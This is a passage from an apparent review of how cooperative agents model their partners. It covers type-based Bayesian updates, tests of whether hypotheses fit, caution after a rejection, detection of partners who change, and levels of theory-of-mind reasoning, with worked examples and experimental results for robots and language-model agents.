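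In the worst case, the agent never finishes its task. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner that alternates between left and right, starting with left, and a task that ends as soon as the agent matches the partner's action. If the agent's only hypothesis is that the partner alternates starting with right, the agent will choose the opposite action forever, always expecting to succeed. But if its hypotheses are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeating", it will succeed by the second step, because both predict that step correctly. Both hypotheses are wrong about half the time, so a set of hypotheses can be quite inaccurate and still be good enough for a particular task.

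The foraging experiments also suggest that HBA can perform well even when its list of types is wrong. In one test, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave HBA two partners whose true types were not on its list, and which sometimes switched type at random. HBA was still more than twice as efficient as three learning algorithms that started without any types when it used the product posterior, and more than three times as efficient when it used the weighted sum. Some of the partners were learners, and HBA often mistook them for one of its simple types, but this did little harm because the learners had come to behave much like those types. The alternating partner is harder because its behaviour depends on its own last move, and neither of the agent's types includes that dependence.

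A designer can add a hypothesis that learns the partner's habits from scratch, so that the list eventually contains something accurate. In the two-job example, a model that records what the partner does after each near and each far choice would soon predict the alternation perfectly. The agent can also run statistical tests to check whether any of its hypotheses fits.

### Belief updates for language-model agents

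Goel and colleagues' Overcooked agent uses a version of the type-based method. A language model chooses the agent's next task, such as washing plates or cooking rice, and a separate Bayesian calculation tracks what the partner is doing. The types are six roles: preparing protein, preparing rice, handling plates, assembling, serving and passing items. The agent identified its partner's work about as accurately as a rival agent did, but acted on that information more often.

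The update is a product posterior over a short window:

belief(role) ∝ prior(role) × ∏ P(partner's action | history, role)

The product restarts each time the partner visibly completes a job, and never covers more than the last ten steps, so old evidence can't delay the agent for long. Each role's prior is proportional to the number of times the partner has completed that job, plus one. If the partner has handled plates three times and served once, plates get a prior of 4/10, serving 2/10 and each of the four other roles 1/10. The agent can't see the program that controls the partner, so it uses its own controller to estimate how probable each action would be in each role. These estimates could mislead it when a partner does the same job in an unusual way.

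Before each belief update, the agent calculates how probable the partner's recent actions were under the role it currently thinks most likely. It does this first because the update may shift the belief to a role that explains the new action well, which would hide the contradiction. The agent interrupts its own job only if this probability is below 0.04, its estimate of the partner's role has been the same for at least three updates, its belief in that role is at least 0.65, and it hasn't interrupted itself in the last six steps. It therefore doesn't ask the language model for a new plan every time the belief changes.

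A product of many probabilities can fall below the threshold even when none of the actions was surprising. Ten actions with a probability of 0.7 each give 0.028, which counts as a contradiction. The trigger also doesn't check whether a different role would change the agent's best response. In practice, the trigger rarely fired. With one group of partners in the open kitchen, the agent interrupted itself twice per episode of 2,400 steps. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 new plans, and letting a second language model decide when to replan led to 119. All three methods earned about the same reward, between 1,480 and 1,533, so the main benefit over these simpler triggers was fewer calls to the language model.

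Goel and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table shows the average reward in the open kitchen for three groups of partners that preferred different kinds of work.

| Version | Plates | Cooking | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1,533 | 337 | 1,420 |
| Interrupts, but the planner doesn't see the belief | 1,405 | 305 | 1,325 |
| Planner sees the belief, but no interruptions | 1,190 | 263 | 1,110 |
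| Neither | 1,080 | 274 | 1,015 |

Using the belief to decide when to replan helped more than describing it to the language model, but rewards varied a lot between games. Compared with the version that never interrupts, the full system earned clearly more reward in only two of seven settings. The evidence that interruptions helped the agent act on what it knew was stronger, with a clear improvement in five of the seven.

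The system did much worse in other kitchens. In a ring-shaped one it scored 663, 231 and 506 with the three groups, while TALENTS, an agent trained specifically for the game, scored 1,019, 935 and 1,237. In a third kitchen, where the players depended on each other most, it never averaged more than 45. Goel and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the language model's planning, which better beliefs can't fix. They also point out that the list of roles is fixed and that they haven't tested the system with people who change strategy partway through a game. If a partner does something outside the six roles, the agent may notice a contradiction, but it will still consider only those six when it updates its belief.

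## Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. The agent became almost certain that the alternating partner was a zone keeper, so it could not tell from its beliefs that both of its types were wrong. A team can sometimes finish its task even with wrong types, so it helps to know how wrong they can be before they do harm.

### Finishing the task with wrong hypotheses

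Albrecht and colleagues studied this by comparing two agents that plan in the same way. The ideal agent always knows its partner's current and future types. The real agent has only beliefs over a list of types, all of which may be wrong. Each earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The table lists four guarantees, from weakest to strongest, with a sufficient condition for each.

| The real agent matches the ideal agent in | Sufficient condition |
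|---|---|
| having some chance of finishing | every action it picks could truly lead to completion |
| being certain to finish eventually | it enters only situations that the ideal agent might enter |
| its minimum probability of finishing | it picks only actions that the ideal agent might pick |
| its probability of finishing by any deadline | a probabilistic bisimulation links the two |

The first three guarantees also require that the list of types is not "critical". A critical list can trap the agent in a loop of actions that it wrongly expects to complete the task, as happened to the agent that had its partner's left-right order backwards. The third guarantee is looser if the agent prefers to finish sooner, because it may then accept a lower chance of finishing at all.

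A probabilistic bisimulation sorts situations into groups so that two processes move between the groups with the same probabilities. The starting situations must share a group, and finished situations can share a group only with other finished ones. The agents can take different actions. For example, if the ideal agent goes down a left-hand corridor and the real agent a right-hand one, the two corridors can share a group as long as the chances of what happens next are the same in both.

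For example, suppose the two-job game ends as soon as the agents pick different jobs, and the partner is nearest-first. The ideal agent goes far and finishes in any given round with probability 0.9. An agent whose only hypothesis is the short-hauler, who goes near with probability 0.7, also goes far. The only groups are "unfinished" and "finished", and both agents move from the first to the second with probability 0.9, so a bisimulation exists even though the hypothesis is wrong. An agent whose only hypothesis is the zone keeper goes near and finishes with probability 0.1 per round. It is still certain to finish eventually, so it has the first three guarantees, but its chance of finishing within three rounds is 27%, compared with 99.9% for the ideal agent.

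Efficient algorithms can check for a bisimulation, but only if they are given the partner's true behaviour. A designer can supply that for simulated partners before deployment, while an agent facing an unfamiliar partner can't. The guarantees also cover only whether and when a task ends, so they don't apply to the ordinary two-job game, where the team earns a reward every round. Albrecht and colleagues leave extending the guarantees to such games for future work.

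### Testing a hypothesis during the task

An agent can test a hypothesis against its partner's record without knowing the truth. Albrecht and Stone describe tests that compare the predicted probabilities with how often the partner took each action over a window of recent steps. In 20 rounds, the alternating partner goes near ten times. A zone keeper would go near ten or more times with probability

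Σ C(20, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0026

where the sum runs over k from 10 to 20, and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of 20. A nearest-first partner would go near ten times or fewer with probability 0.000007. Both hypotheses fail clearly.

Counting near choices ignores their order. A partner that alternates between jobs makes ten near choices in 20 rounds. The hypothesis that it flips a fair coin every round would pass, since it also predicts about ten. Counting how often the partner switches jobs would reveal the error, because the alternating partner switches all 19 times, which a coin-flipper would do in about one in 500,000 runs of 20 rounds. A designer therefore has to think about how a hypothesis might be wrong before choosing what to measure.

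Albrecht and colleagues' own test also handles hypotheses whose predictions change from step to step, and it can combine several measures:

1. After each of the partner's actions, the agent adds the action to a real record. It also draws an action from the hypothesis and adds that to a simulated record.
2. It scores how well each record fits the hypothesis, and averages the difference between the two scores over all the steps so far.
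3. It generates more simulated records, 50 in most of the experiments, and compares each with the first simulated record in the same way. This shows what differences to expect if the hypothesis is correct.
4. It fits a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to those differences. The p-value is the curve's height at the real difference divided by its height at the peak. The agent rejects the hypothesis if this is below 0.01.

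On a symmetrical bell curve, this threshold gives false alarms about 0.24% of the time, rather than 1%. A p-value normally measures the area in the tail of a curve, but this test uses a ratio of heights, which falls below 0.01 about three standard deviations from the centre.

They used three scores. The first divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the partner's action by the highest probability it gave to any action. Under the zone-keeper hypothesis, going far scores 1 and going near scores 0.25, so a true zone keeper averages 0.85 and the alternating partner averages 0.625. The second compares the probability of the partner's action with the probabilities of the actions that the hypothesis would typically produce. The third measures the overlap between the partner's action frequencies and the hypothesis's average prediction. Under the coin-flip hypothesis, none of these scores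 would detect that the partner alternates, so the designer would have to add one that measures how often the partner switches.

In the main experiment, Albrecht and colleagues simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each. The partner's action probabilities were random and changed at every step, and the agent had the correct hypothesis in half of the interactions. Most combinations of scores led to the right decision at nearly every step, whether the partner had 2, 10 or 20 actions. The frequency score alone was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because partners with random, changing probabilities all use every action about equally often in the long run. With 20 actions, 100 simulated records and all three scores, each update took less than 1 millisecond, or less than 10 milliseconds when the agent refitted the curve.

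The accuracy figures are averages over 10,000 steps, so a test that needed 100 steps to reject a wrong hypothesis would still score 99%. They are weak evidence of how well the test would work on a partner the agent meets for only 50 rounds.

The test was much less reliable at rejecting wrong hypotheses about partners that react to the agent, because the agent sees only the reactions that its own actions provoke. Choosing actions at random exposed more of the partner's behaviour and improved accuracy, but it reduces the team's earnings. With a zone keeper, an agent that picks jobs at random earns 5.4 a round instead of 8.8. Some undetected errors are harmless because they concern reactions that the agent has no reason to provoke.

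### What to do after a rejection

Rejecting a model doesn't give the agent a better one. Under the zone-keeper hypothesis, the agent goes to the near job every round, which is the best fixed choice with the alternating partner, so the agent gains nothing by rejecting the hypothesis until it has a better policy. Albrecht and colleagues suggest trying new types or falling back on a "maximin" policy, which makes the worst possible result as good as it can be. The agent could also ask its partner what it is doing, though asking has drawbacks too.

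Learning a new type takes little new data here because the agent can reuse its record of what the partner did after each near and each far choice. In 20 rounds, the partner went far after all ten near choices and near after all nine far choices that were followed by another choice. If every count starts at 1, the agent predicts a near choice with probability 0.91 after a far one and 0.08 after a near one. From round 21 it picks the right job every time. Longer patterns need more data, since a habit that depends on the last five choices has 32 cases to learn.

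Under the maximin policy, the agent chooses at random, going near with probability 0.625. This earns 6.25 on average whatever the partner does, as long as the partner can't predict which job the agent will pick. The table compares the average reward per round, including the reward when the agent mistakenly rejects a true zone keeper.

| Response | Alternating partner | Zone keeper, rejected by mistake |
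|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 7 | 8.8 |
| Maximin policy | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Learn the partner's habits | 10 | 8.8, once it has enough data |
| Ask, and get a correct description | 10, less the price | 8.8, less the price |

The cautious policy earns less than the wrong model did, even when rejecting that model was correct. Caution makes more sense when the worst outcome is a serious accident than when it is a wasted trip.

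Repeated testing makes mistaken rejections more likely. If the agent tests the zone-keeper hypothesis every 20 rounds and rejects it after ten or more near choices, the chance of at least one mistaken rejection in 1,000 rounds is 12%. Lowering the limit to eight near choices would catch errors sooner but raise that chance to 80%. If the agent responds to a mistaken rejection by switching permanently to maximin, it loses 2.55 a round. If it instead adds a new type and keeps the old ones, later evidence can correct the mistake.

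Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained policies against whichever mix of partners was worst for them. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where players can gain by betraying each other, the maximin policy had a better worst result with its training partners than a policy trained on an even mix (3.00 against 2.00), but a lower average (7.69 against 8.54). It had learned mainly to betray, and responded poorly to a cooperative partner. Another policy minimised the largest regret, the gap between its score with a partner and the best possible score with that partner. It averaged 8.23, and its largest regret was 3.79, compared with 9.00 for maximin. Minimising regret seems a better goal for a team, since it counts missed cooperation as a loss.

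In a cooking game with unfamiliar partners, the maximin policy averaged 196 and the even-mix policy averaged 151, with worst results of 66 and 34 respectively. But the maximin policy also had the higher average with its training partners, even though the even-mix policy was trained to maximise that average. The even-mix policy evidently fell well short of maximising it, so some of the gap probably reflects how the policies learned.

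An agent can also become cautious gradually. In inverse planning, the number β represents how reliably a partner picks its best action. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β as the robot's confidence in its model of a person. When the person does something unlikely under the model, the robot lowers β. Its predictions then spread over more possible movements, and it plans more conservatively. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses only two values of β, high and low, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule.

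Suppose the high confidence value is 1, the low value is 0.1, and a step the wrong way lowers the person's reward by 2. Under the model, such a step has probability 0.12 at high confidence and 0.45 at low confidence. If the robot starts with even odds, one wrong step lowers its probability of high confidence to 0.21. If it starts at 0.95, that probability falls below one half only after three wrong steps. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) computes such delays for a robot moving near a person, and also finds that an optimistic prior makes a wrong model harder to detect.

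Spreading out predictions suits collision avoidance because the robot can usually keep its distance. The agent in the two-job example has no similarly cautious option. If it considers both picks equally likely, it chooses the near job, which is the wrong one with a nearest-first partner.

### Partners that change

A hypothesis can also fail because the partner has changed. The agent may then already have the right type on its list, and needs only to stop relying on old evidence. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes how TALENTS, the agent trained for Overcooked, does this. It groups recorded play into strategies, each of which predicts the partner's next action. After each action, it reduces the weight of strategies that predicted badly, then applies a rule called fixed share:

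new weight = (1 − α) × weight + α / K

where K is the number of strategies and α is a small number. No strategy's weight can fall below α/K, so any of them can recover quickly. With two types, this is the same as assuming that the partner switches between rounds with probability α/2.

When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the fixed-share step failed to update its belief and earned less in the second half. TALENTS also scored significantly higher than two other agents in a study with 119 people, but those agents differed from it in more than how they forget, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of fixed share.

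TALENTS treats an unfamiliar partner as the closest strategy it knows. The paper argues that the agent will then do no worse than the best response to that strategy, but the theorem behind this claim is about prediction errors, not how well the agent performs. With the partner who goes near with probability 0.6, for example, the agent chooses the wrong job if it responds to the type that best predicts the partner.

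Change-point detection looks for when the partner switches, so the agent can keep all its evidence until then. For example, the agent could abandon "nearest-first" once its partner has gone far five times in the last ten rounds. A true nearest-first partner does this in 0.16% of ten-round windows. If the partner has become a zone keeper, the agent notices after about six rounds and has lost about 40 by then. The weighted sum described earlier reacts about twice as fast but gives more false alarms.

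Mirsky and colleagues describe ConvCPD, which turns the likelihoods of known types over time into an image and trains a neural network to spot changes in it. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* compares newer detectors in a simulation of two robot arms, one of which might change its behavior, for example from helping to blocking. A Bayesian change-point method, which estimates how long ago the last change occurred, caught 58% of switches within three steps, while the paper's own detector, UA-ToM, caught 86%. All the detectors caught every switch within five steps.

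Without detection, the arms came within 10 centimetres of each other 2.34 times per episode after the switch, compared with an average of 1.11 with detection. The paper calls this a 52% reduction in collisions, but a longer test in the same paper doesn't support it. In that test, the robot had 2.4 such close approaches without detection, 2.6 with UA-ToM and 2.6 when it was told exactly when the switch happened. Two other detectors did worse, at 3.4 and 3.5. Noticing a change evidently doesn't help much unless the robot also responds to it well.

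### When an update makes a person's model wrong

People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces this 95% accurate system with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may treat some of them wrongly.

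The researchers tested the problem with an online game. An AI called Marvin labeled each of 150 objects as defective or not, and the player could accept its answer or work out the right one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while working it out earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every answer would break even. Players could do better by learning where it failed, for instance on blue squares. After 75 objects, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, while for others it introduced new errors.

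Players whose update introduced no new errors did better than players with no update, but those who had to learn new errors did worse, even though their Marvin was more accurate. A player who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails earns 3.2 cents per object on average. If the update moves all the errors to objects on which the player has learned to trust Marvin, and the player doesn't adjust, average earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

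Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Performance improved every time, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. To raise it, they added an extra training penalty for errors on cases the old system had got right. Moderate gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but larger gains could reduce it a lot.

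The developer can also make the system's errors easier to learn. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) that people learned an AI's errors more easily when the errors depended on few features and occurred consistently, and that these properties also affected the team's results. A system that always fails on blue squares may therefore be a better teammate than a slightly more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

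## Choosing how many levels of mutual reasoning to model

A doctor who learns where an AI system fails is modelling the system, which usually has no model of the doctor. When both partners model each other, each has to decide how many levels of "what you think I will do" to consider. Modelling more levels takes more computation and can make the team's results worse.

### Models inside models

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call their framework for this kind of reasoning the interactive POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes how one agent should plan when it can't see the full state of the world. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. In an interactive POMDP, each state also includes a model of the partner, which may cover the partner's own beliefs.

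After each step, the agent updates its belief as follows:

1. For each candidate model, it works out how likely the partner was to take each action.
2. It predicts how those actions, combined with its own, would have changed the world.
3. It gives more weight to the combinations of state and model that make its own observation likely.
4. It considers what the partner may have observed, and updates the partner's beliefs inside each model.

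The fourth step makes deep models require a lot of computation. If the partner's model contains a model of the agent, the agent has to run the same four steps from the partner's side, and so on down to level 0, where the other agent is treated as noise. In the tiger problem, a level-0 agent might assume that each door has a 10% chance of opening at every step. The tiger may have moved if a door opened, so the agent gives less weight to earlier growls. It can never learn that its partner only listens, because the amount of noise is fixed.

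The number of planning problems grows exponentially with depth. With a limited number of steps, each problem is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient general method is known for solving them. With unlimited steps, no algorithm can solve all of them. Merging equivalent models leaves fewer at each level but doesn't stop the exponential growth. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, track a random sample of beliefs at each level. This reduces the computation needed to handle beliefs, but not to search through possible plans. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) predicts the partner with a simpler nested model, and the computation this requires grows only linearly with depth.

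### Two people in a corridor

Suppose two people walk towards each other on the same side of a corridor. Each can keep going or step across to the other side, and they pass only if exactly one of them steps across. An order-0 walker expects the other person to keep going, so steps across. An order-1 walker expects the other person to step across, so keeps going. An order-2 walker expects an order-1 partner, who would keep going, so steps across.

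| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | blocked | pass | blocked |
| Order 1 | pass | blocked | pass |
| Order 2 | blocked | pass | blocked |

Two order-0 walkers step across at the same time, meet again on the other side, and may repeat this several times. Two order-1 walkers walk up to each other and stop. When the walkers are one order apart, the higher-order one predicts the other correctly, which is enough for them to pass.

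With only two options, the action alternates with each order, so an order-0 walker could also pass an order-3 walker. In a game with more options, a difference of three might fail. A difference of one is safer because the higher-order agent's model of its partner is then correct by definition.

A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a similar problem in a cooperative card game. Players can leave room for cards their partner may hold, but a player who does this too much can no longer play their own cards. The paper argues that one player should therefore reason exactly one order above the other.

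The corridor problem can also be solved without reasoning about the other person. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022), an equation governs the robot's preference for passing on the left or right. The robot is guaranteed to commit to a side, even if nothing favours either one. In experiments, it passed people reliably even when they chose the side that conflicted with its initial bias.

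### Language-model agents at fixed orders

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* tested agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B in problems like the corridor. In the simplest one, two agents chose between two options for 15 rounds and earned 5 points whenever they chose differently, for a maximum of 75. In one version, each agent remembered only its partner's last choice, and in another, it knew how often its partner had chosen each option. The other tasks were two grids in which the agents had to get past each other, and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. The researchers ran each pairing 30 times.

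| Task | One order apart | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, last choice only (points) | 75 | 0 |
| Two options, running counts (points) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Wider grid (steps, at most 30) | 6 | 23 to 30 |
| Narrower grid (steps, at most 30) | 7 to 8 | 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

Two agents choosing at random would average 37.5 points in the first game, so reasoning about each other at the wrong orders was much worse than guessing. However, every game started with both agents on the same option. With random starts, about half the pairs would have begun on different options and stayed there. The zeros therefore show that these pairs can't recover from a clash, but not that they would clash from every start.

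Each agent was also certain that its partner reasoned exactly one order below it, no matter how often this led to a wrong prediction. In the interactive POMDP framework of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, by contrast, a level-2 agent can consider partners at both lower levels and learn which level its partner uses.

### Estimating the partner's order

The study's adaptive agent fixes this by treating orders 0, 1 and 2 as three hypotheses about its partner. Each hypothesis predicts the partner's next action, and the agent chooses the action that goes best with one of these predictions. The researchers compared two ways of choosing which prediction to use. "Follow the leader" uses the order that has made the fewest mistakes so far. The other method, Hedge, updates a weight for each order:

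new weight = old weight × e⁻¹ if the prediction was wrong, and unchanged if it was right

Hedge then picks an order at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose the partner twice takes the action that orders 0 and 2 predict but order 1 doesn't. The weights become 1, 0.14 and 1, so Hedge picks order 1 only 6% of the time. The weights still don't distinguish order 0 from order 2, but that doesn't matter in this game because both lead to the same action.

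In the two-option game with partners of fixed order, follow the leader scored 70 or 75 and Hedge scored between 70 and about 73. But when two adaptive agents with one-round memory played each other, the follow-the-leader pair scored 0 and the Hedge pair scored about 68.

The follow-the-leader pair fails because both agents make the same correction at the same time. Suppose both chose A in the last round and start by assuming an order-0 partner, which fits their scores with fixed partners. Each expects the other to switch to B, so both stay on A. An order-1 partner would have stayed, so each now assumes order 1, expects the other to stay again, and switches to B. Each of the three hypotheses has now been wrong once, and both agents go back to assuming order 0.

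Hedge breaks this pattern because the two agents draw their orders independently, which gives them a roughly even chance of choosing different options in each round. Once they do, all three orders predict that the partner will stay where it is, so the agents stay coordinated. If the chance were exactly even, they would lose one round on average and score 70, close to the actual result.

Two follow-the-leader agents did not have this problem in Overcooked. They took 51 steps, about the same as two Hedge agents. The researchers suggest that agents choose less consistently in this kitchen because it is more complicated, and inconsistency would help two identical agents stop making the same moves at the same time.

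The researchers also paired agents of different kinds in Overcooked, including a planning program and an agent trained specifically for the game. The adaptive agents averaged 48 and 49 steps across their partners, while agents fixed at orders 0, 1 and 2 averaged 65, 56 and 60. The specially trained agent also averaged 49, so adapting had an advantage over fixed orders but not over training for the game. The adaptive agents mostly treated the planning program and the trained agent as order 0.

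Matching orders mattered less when the researchers added a third option and made the language model's choices more random. The agents still earned 5 points for choosing differently, but two of the three options now differed from any choice the partner made, so a wrong prediction would often do no harm. Randomness also helps pairs escape from a clash, but it can disrupt pairs that are already coordinated. Across the two versions of the game, pairs one order apart scored between 46.5 and 74, and the others between 35.3 and 66. Random choices would have earned 50. The researchers made both changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

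An agent that knows its partner's order still has to carry out the right number of reasoning steps. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four language models in non-cooperative games designed so that nearly every order up to 10 leads to a different action. When they told the models the opponent's order, three chose the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but was within one order of the right answer in at least 91%. It computed each step correctly but tended to stop one step early at depths beyond 4, which in the corridor example would cause a collision.

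The models did much worse in some games when they had to work out the opponent's order from 30 past actions. Even when those actions contained little noise, accuracy ranged from 80–90% in one game to under 3% in another. When the opponent wasn't reasoning at all, the models often identified its action correctly but then reasoned several steps too far. The task would be easier if a partner's order never changed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that language-model agents keep the same order throughout a repeated game.

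### When a second level helps a team

Deeper reasoning can help two agents learn to communicate, as well as stop them from clashing. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated pairs of agents that had to invent a way to communicate. Each agent has a token that starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid. The Sender knows where both tokens should end up and moves first. The Receiver has to guess its own target from the Sender's movements, and afterwards both learn only whether they succeeded.

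The table shows the average number of failures before a pair had succeeded with all 56 combinations of targets. In each cell, the first number is for Senders that prefer short routes, and the second is for Senders that prefer short routes passing through the Receiver's target, as people tend to do.

| | Order-0 Receiver | Order-1 Receiver | Order-2 Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-0 Sender | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
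| Order-1 Sender | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| Order-2 Sender | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two order-0 agents make about 13 errors per combination, while guessing would produce about four. The Sender assumes that the Receiver always responds to a route in the same way, so if the Receiver goes to tile 6 after a certain route, the Sender expects it to go there whenever that route is repeated. But the Receiver knows only that tile 6 was wrong, so it tries a different tile next time. An order-1 Receiver avoids this problem because it infers that the Sender now associates the route with tile 6, and goes there when it sees the route again.

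With this Receiver, a Sender that prefers short routes has the fewest failures at order 0, with 49, compared with 139 at order 1 and 52 at order 2. When Senders instead prefer routes through the Receiver's target, an order-2 Sender never fails with an order-1 Receiver. It can tell, for example, that moving right, up, left and left would leave the Receiver with two plausible targets, while up, right, left and left would leave only one. The second level of reasoning helps here because the Receiver already has a reasonable expectation about what a route means.

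An agent's order in these simulations is the highest it can use, so an order-2 agent can also reason at order 0 or 1 if that predicts its partner better. This flexibility may be why two order-2 agents also never failed when the Sender preferred routes through the target, even though two agents fixed at order 2 would get stuck in the corridor.

Modeling more levels of reasoning can also help when interests partly conflict. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) found that first-order and then second-order reasoning improved an agent's results in a negotiation game, with diminishing returns after that. Later work by de Weerd found that theory of mind gave negotiators a larger advantage when more features of the environment changed over time.

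### When every depth gives the same poor answer

In some tasks, adding levels changes nothing because the bottom level leaves out teamwork. *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two agents on a grid. Each moves one square and collects the number it lands on. If they land on the same square, the team earns twice the sum of their individual rewards.

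| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 (agent A) | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (agent B) |
| 1 | 1 | 15 |

At level 0, A goes left and B goes down, and the team earns 30. At level 1, A expects B to go down, so going left is still its best move. B reasons the same way, and neither agent's move changes at any higher level. But if A went right and B went up, they would meet on the 10 and earn 40. Neither agent switches because each expects the other not to, and going to the 10 alone would reduce the team's total to 25.

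The proposed solution is to add partner models that learn at level 0. The agent simulates B with many possible policies for A, including some in which A goes right. In those simulations, B tries different moves and discovers that going up earns 40. The agent then has a cooperative B among its models and can respond to it. In a three-step version of the grid task, this raised the expected reward from 25.7 to as much as 41.9, compared with 43.9 for a plan computed centrally for both agents. In a task where two agents could push a large box together, the expected reward rose from 4.8 to as much as 76.5, compared with 85.2 for the central plan. Generating and solving the new models took most of the computing time.

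All the levels of reasoning can also be trained at the same time. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) did this for the card game Hanabi in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, and the resulting agents played competitively with unfamiliar partners.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot that learns from a person also has to choose how many levels of reasoning to model. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish four cases. A literal person (order 0) simply does the task well, and a literal robot (order 1) assumes that the person is doing so. A pedagogic person (order 2) chooses actions that will teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot (order 3) assumes that the person is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) builds a robot on the same four steps and shows that, for the problems it considers, stopping at order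 3 is enough to reach an optimal joint solution.

In one of Milli and Dragan's examples, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. A robot that starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 1/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and at zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic.

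To see what this costs, suppose crossing the grass earns the robot 3 if it is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, while the pavement earns 0. The literal robot crosses even after seeing the person on the pavement, because 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 is positive. The pedagogic robot crosses only if the person did. Their average rewards are:

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
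| Pedagogic robot | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in the same order in any game with a shared reward. If U is the team's reward, H₀ and H₁ are the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ are the literal and pedagogic robot, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁. The second holds because, by assumption, a literal robot does at least as well with a person who teaches as with one who doesn't. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to H₀. So a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

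They conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice, and its worst result is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's. But the proof compares rewards with two different people, not the losses from assuming the wrong kind of person. In the grass example, wrongly assuming a literal person loses 0.50, while wrongly assuming a pedagogic one loses 0.25. With these losses, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach, so the theorem doesn't settle which robot to use when the mix of people is known.

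The human data are a stronger argument for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan reused an experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them, and also earned the learner's points. This second group more often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles. The robots then had to guess which colours were safe.

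As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly so. The pedagogic robot did better in simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem was that real people taught differently from the model.

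One reason is that some of them may not have been teaching much. The literal model fitted 30% of the would-be teachers better than the pedagogic model did. In a simulation of that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

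The pedagogic robot was also no more accurate when it used a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, even though the mixture fitted the would-be teachers' behaviour much better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan show why with a small data set of two goals and three actions. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another model does, but gives the true goals a lower joint probability (0.125 compared with 0.148). It is better at predicting an action that reveals the goal under either model, but does worse on the only action that leaves the goal uncertain.

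They suggest making robots easier to teach instead of making robots that assume they are being taught. The order-2 Sender that never failed with an order-1 Receiver illustrates how well this can work, because a teacher can choose clear signals when the learner interprets them in a simple, predictable way.

### Where to stop

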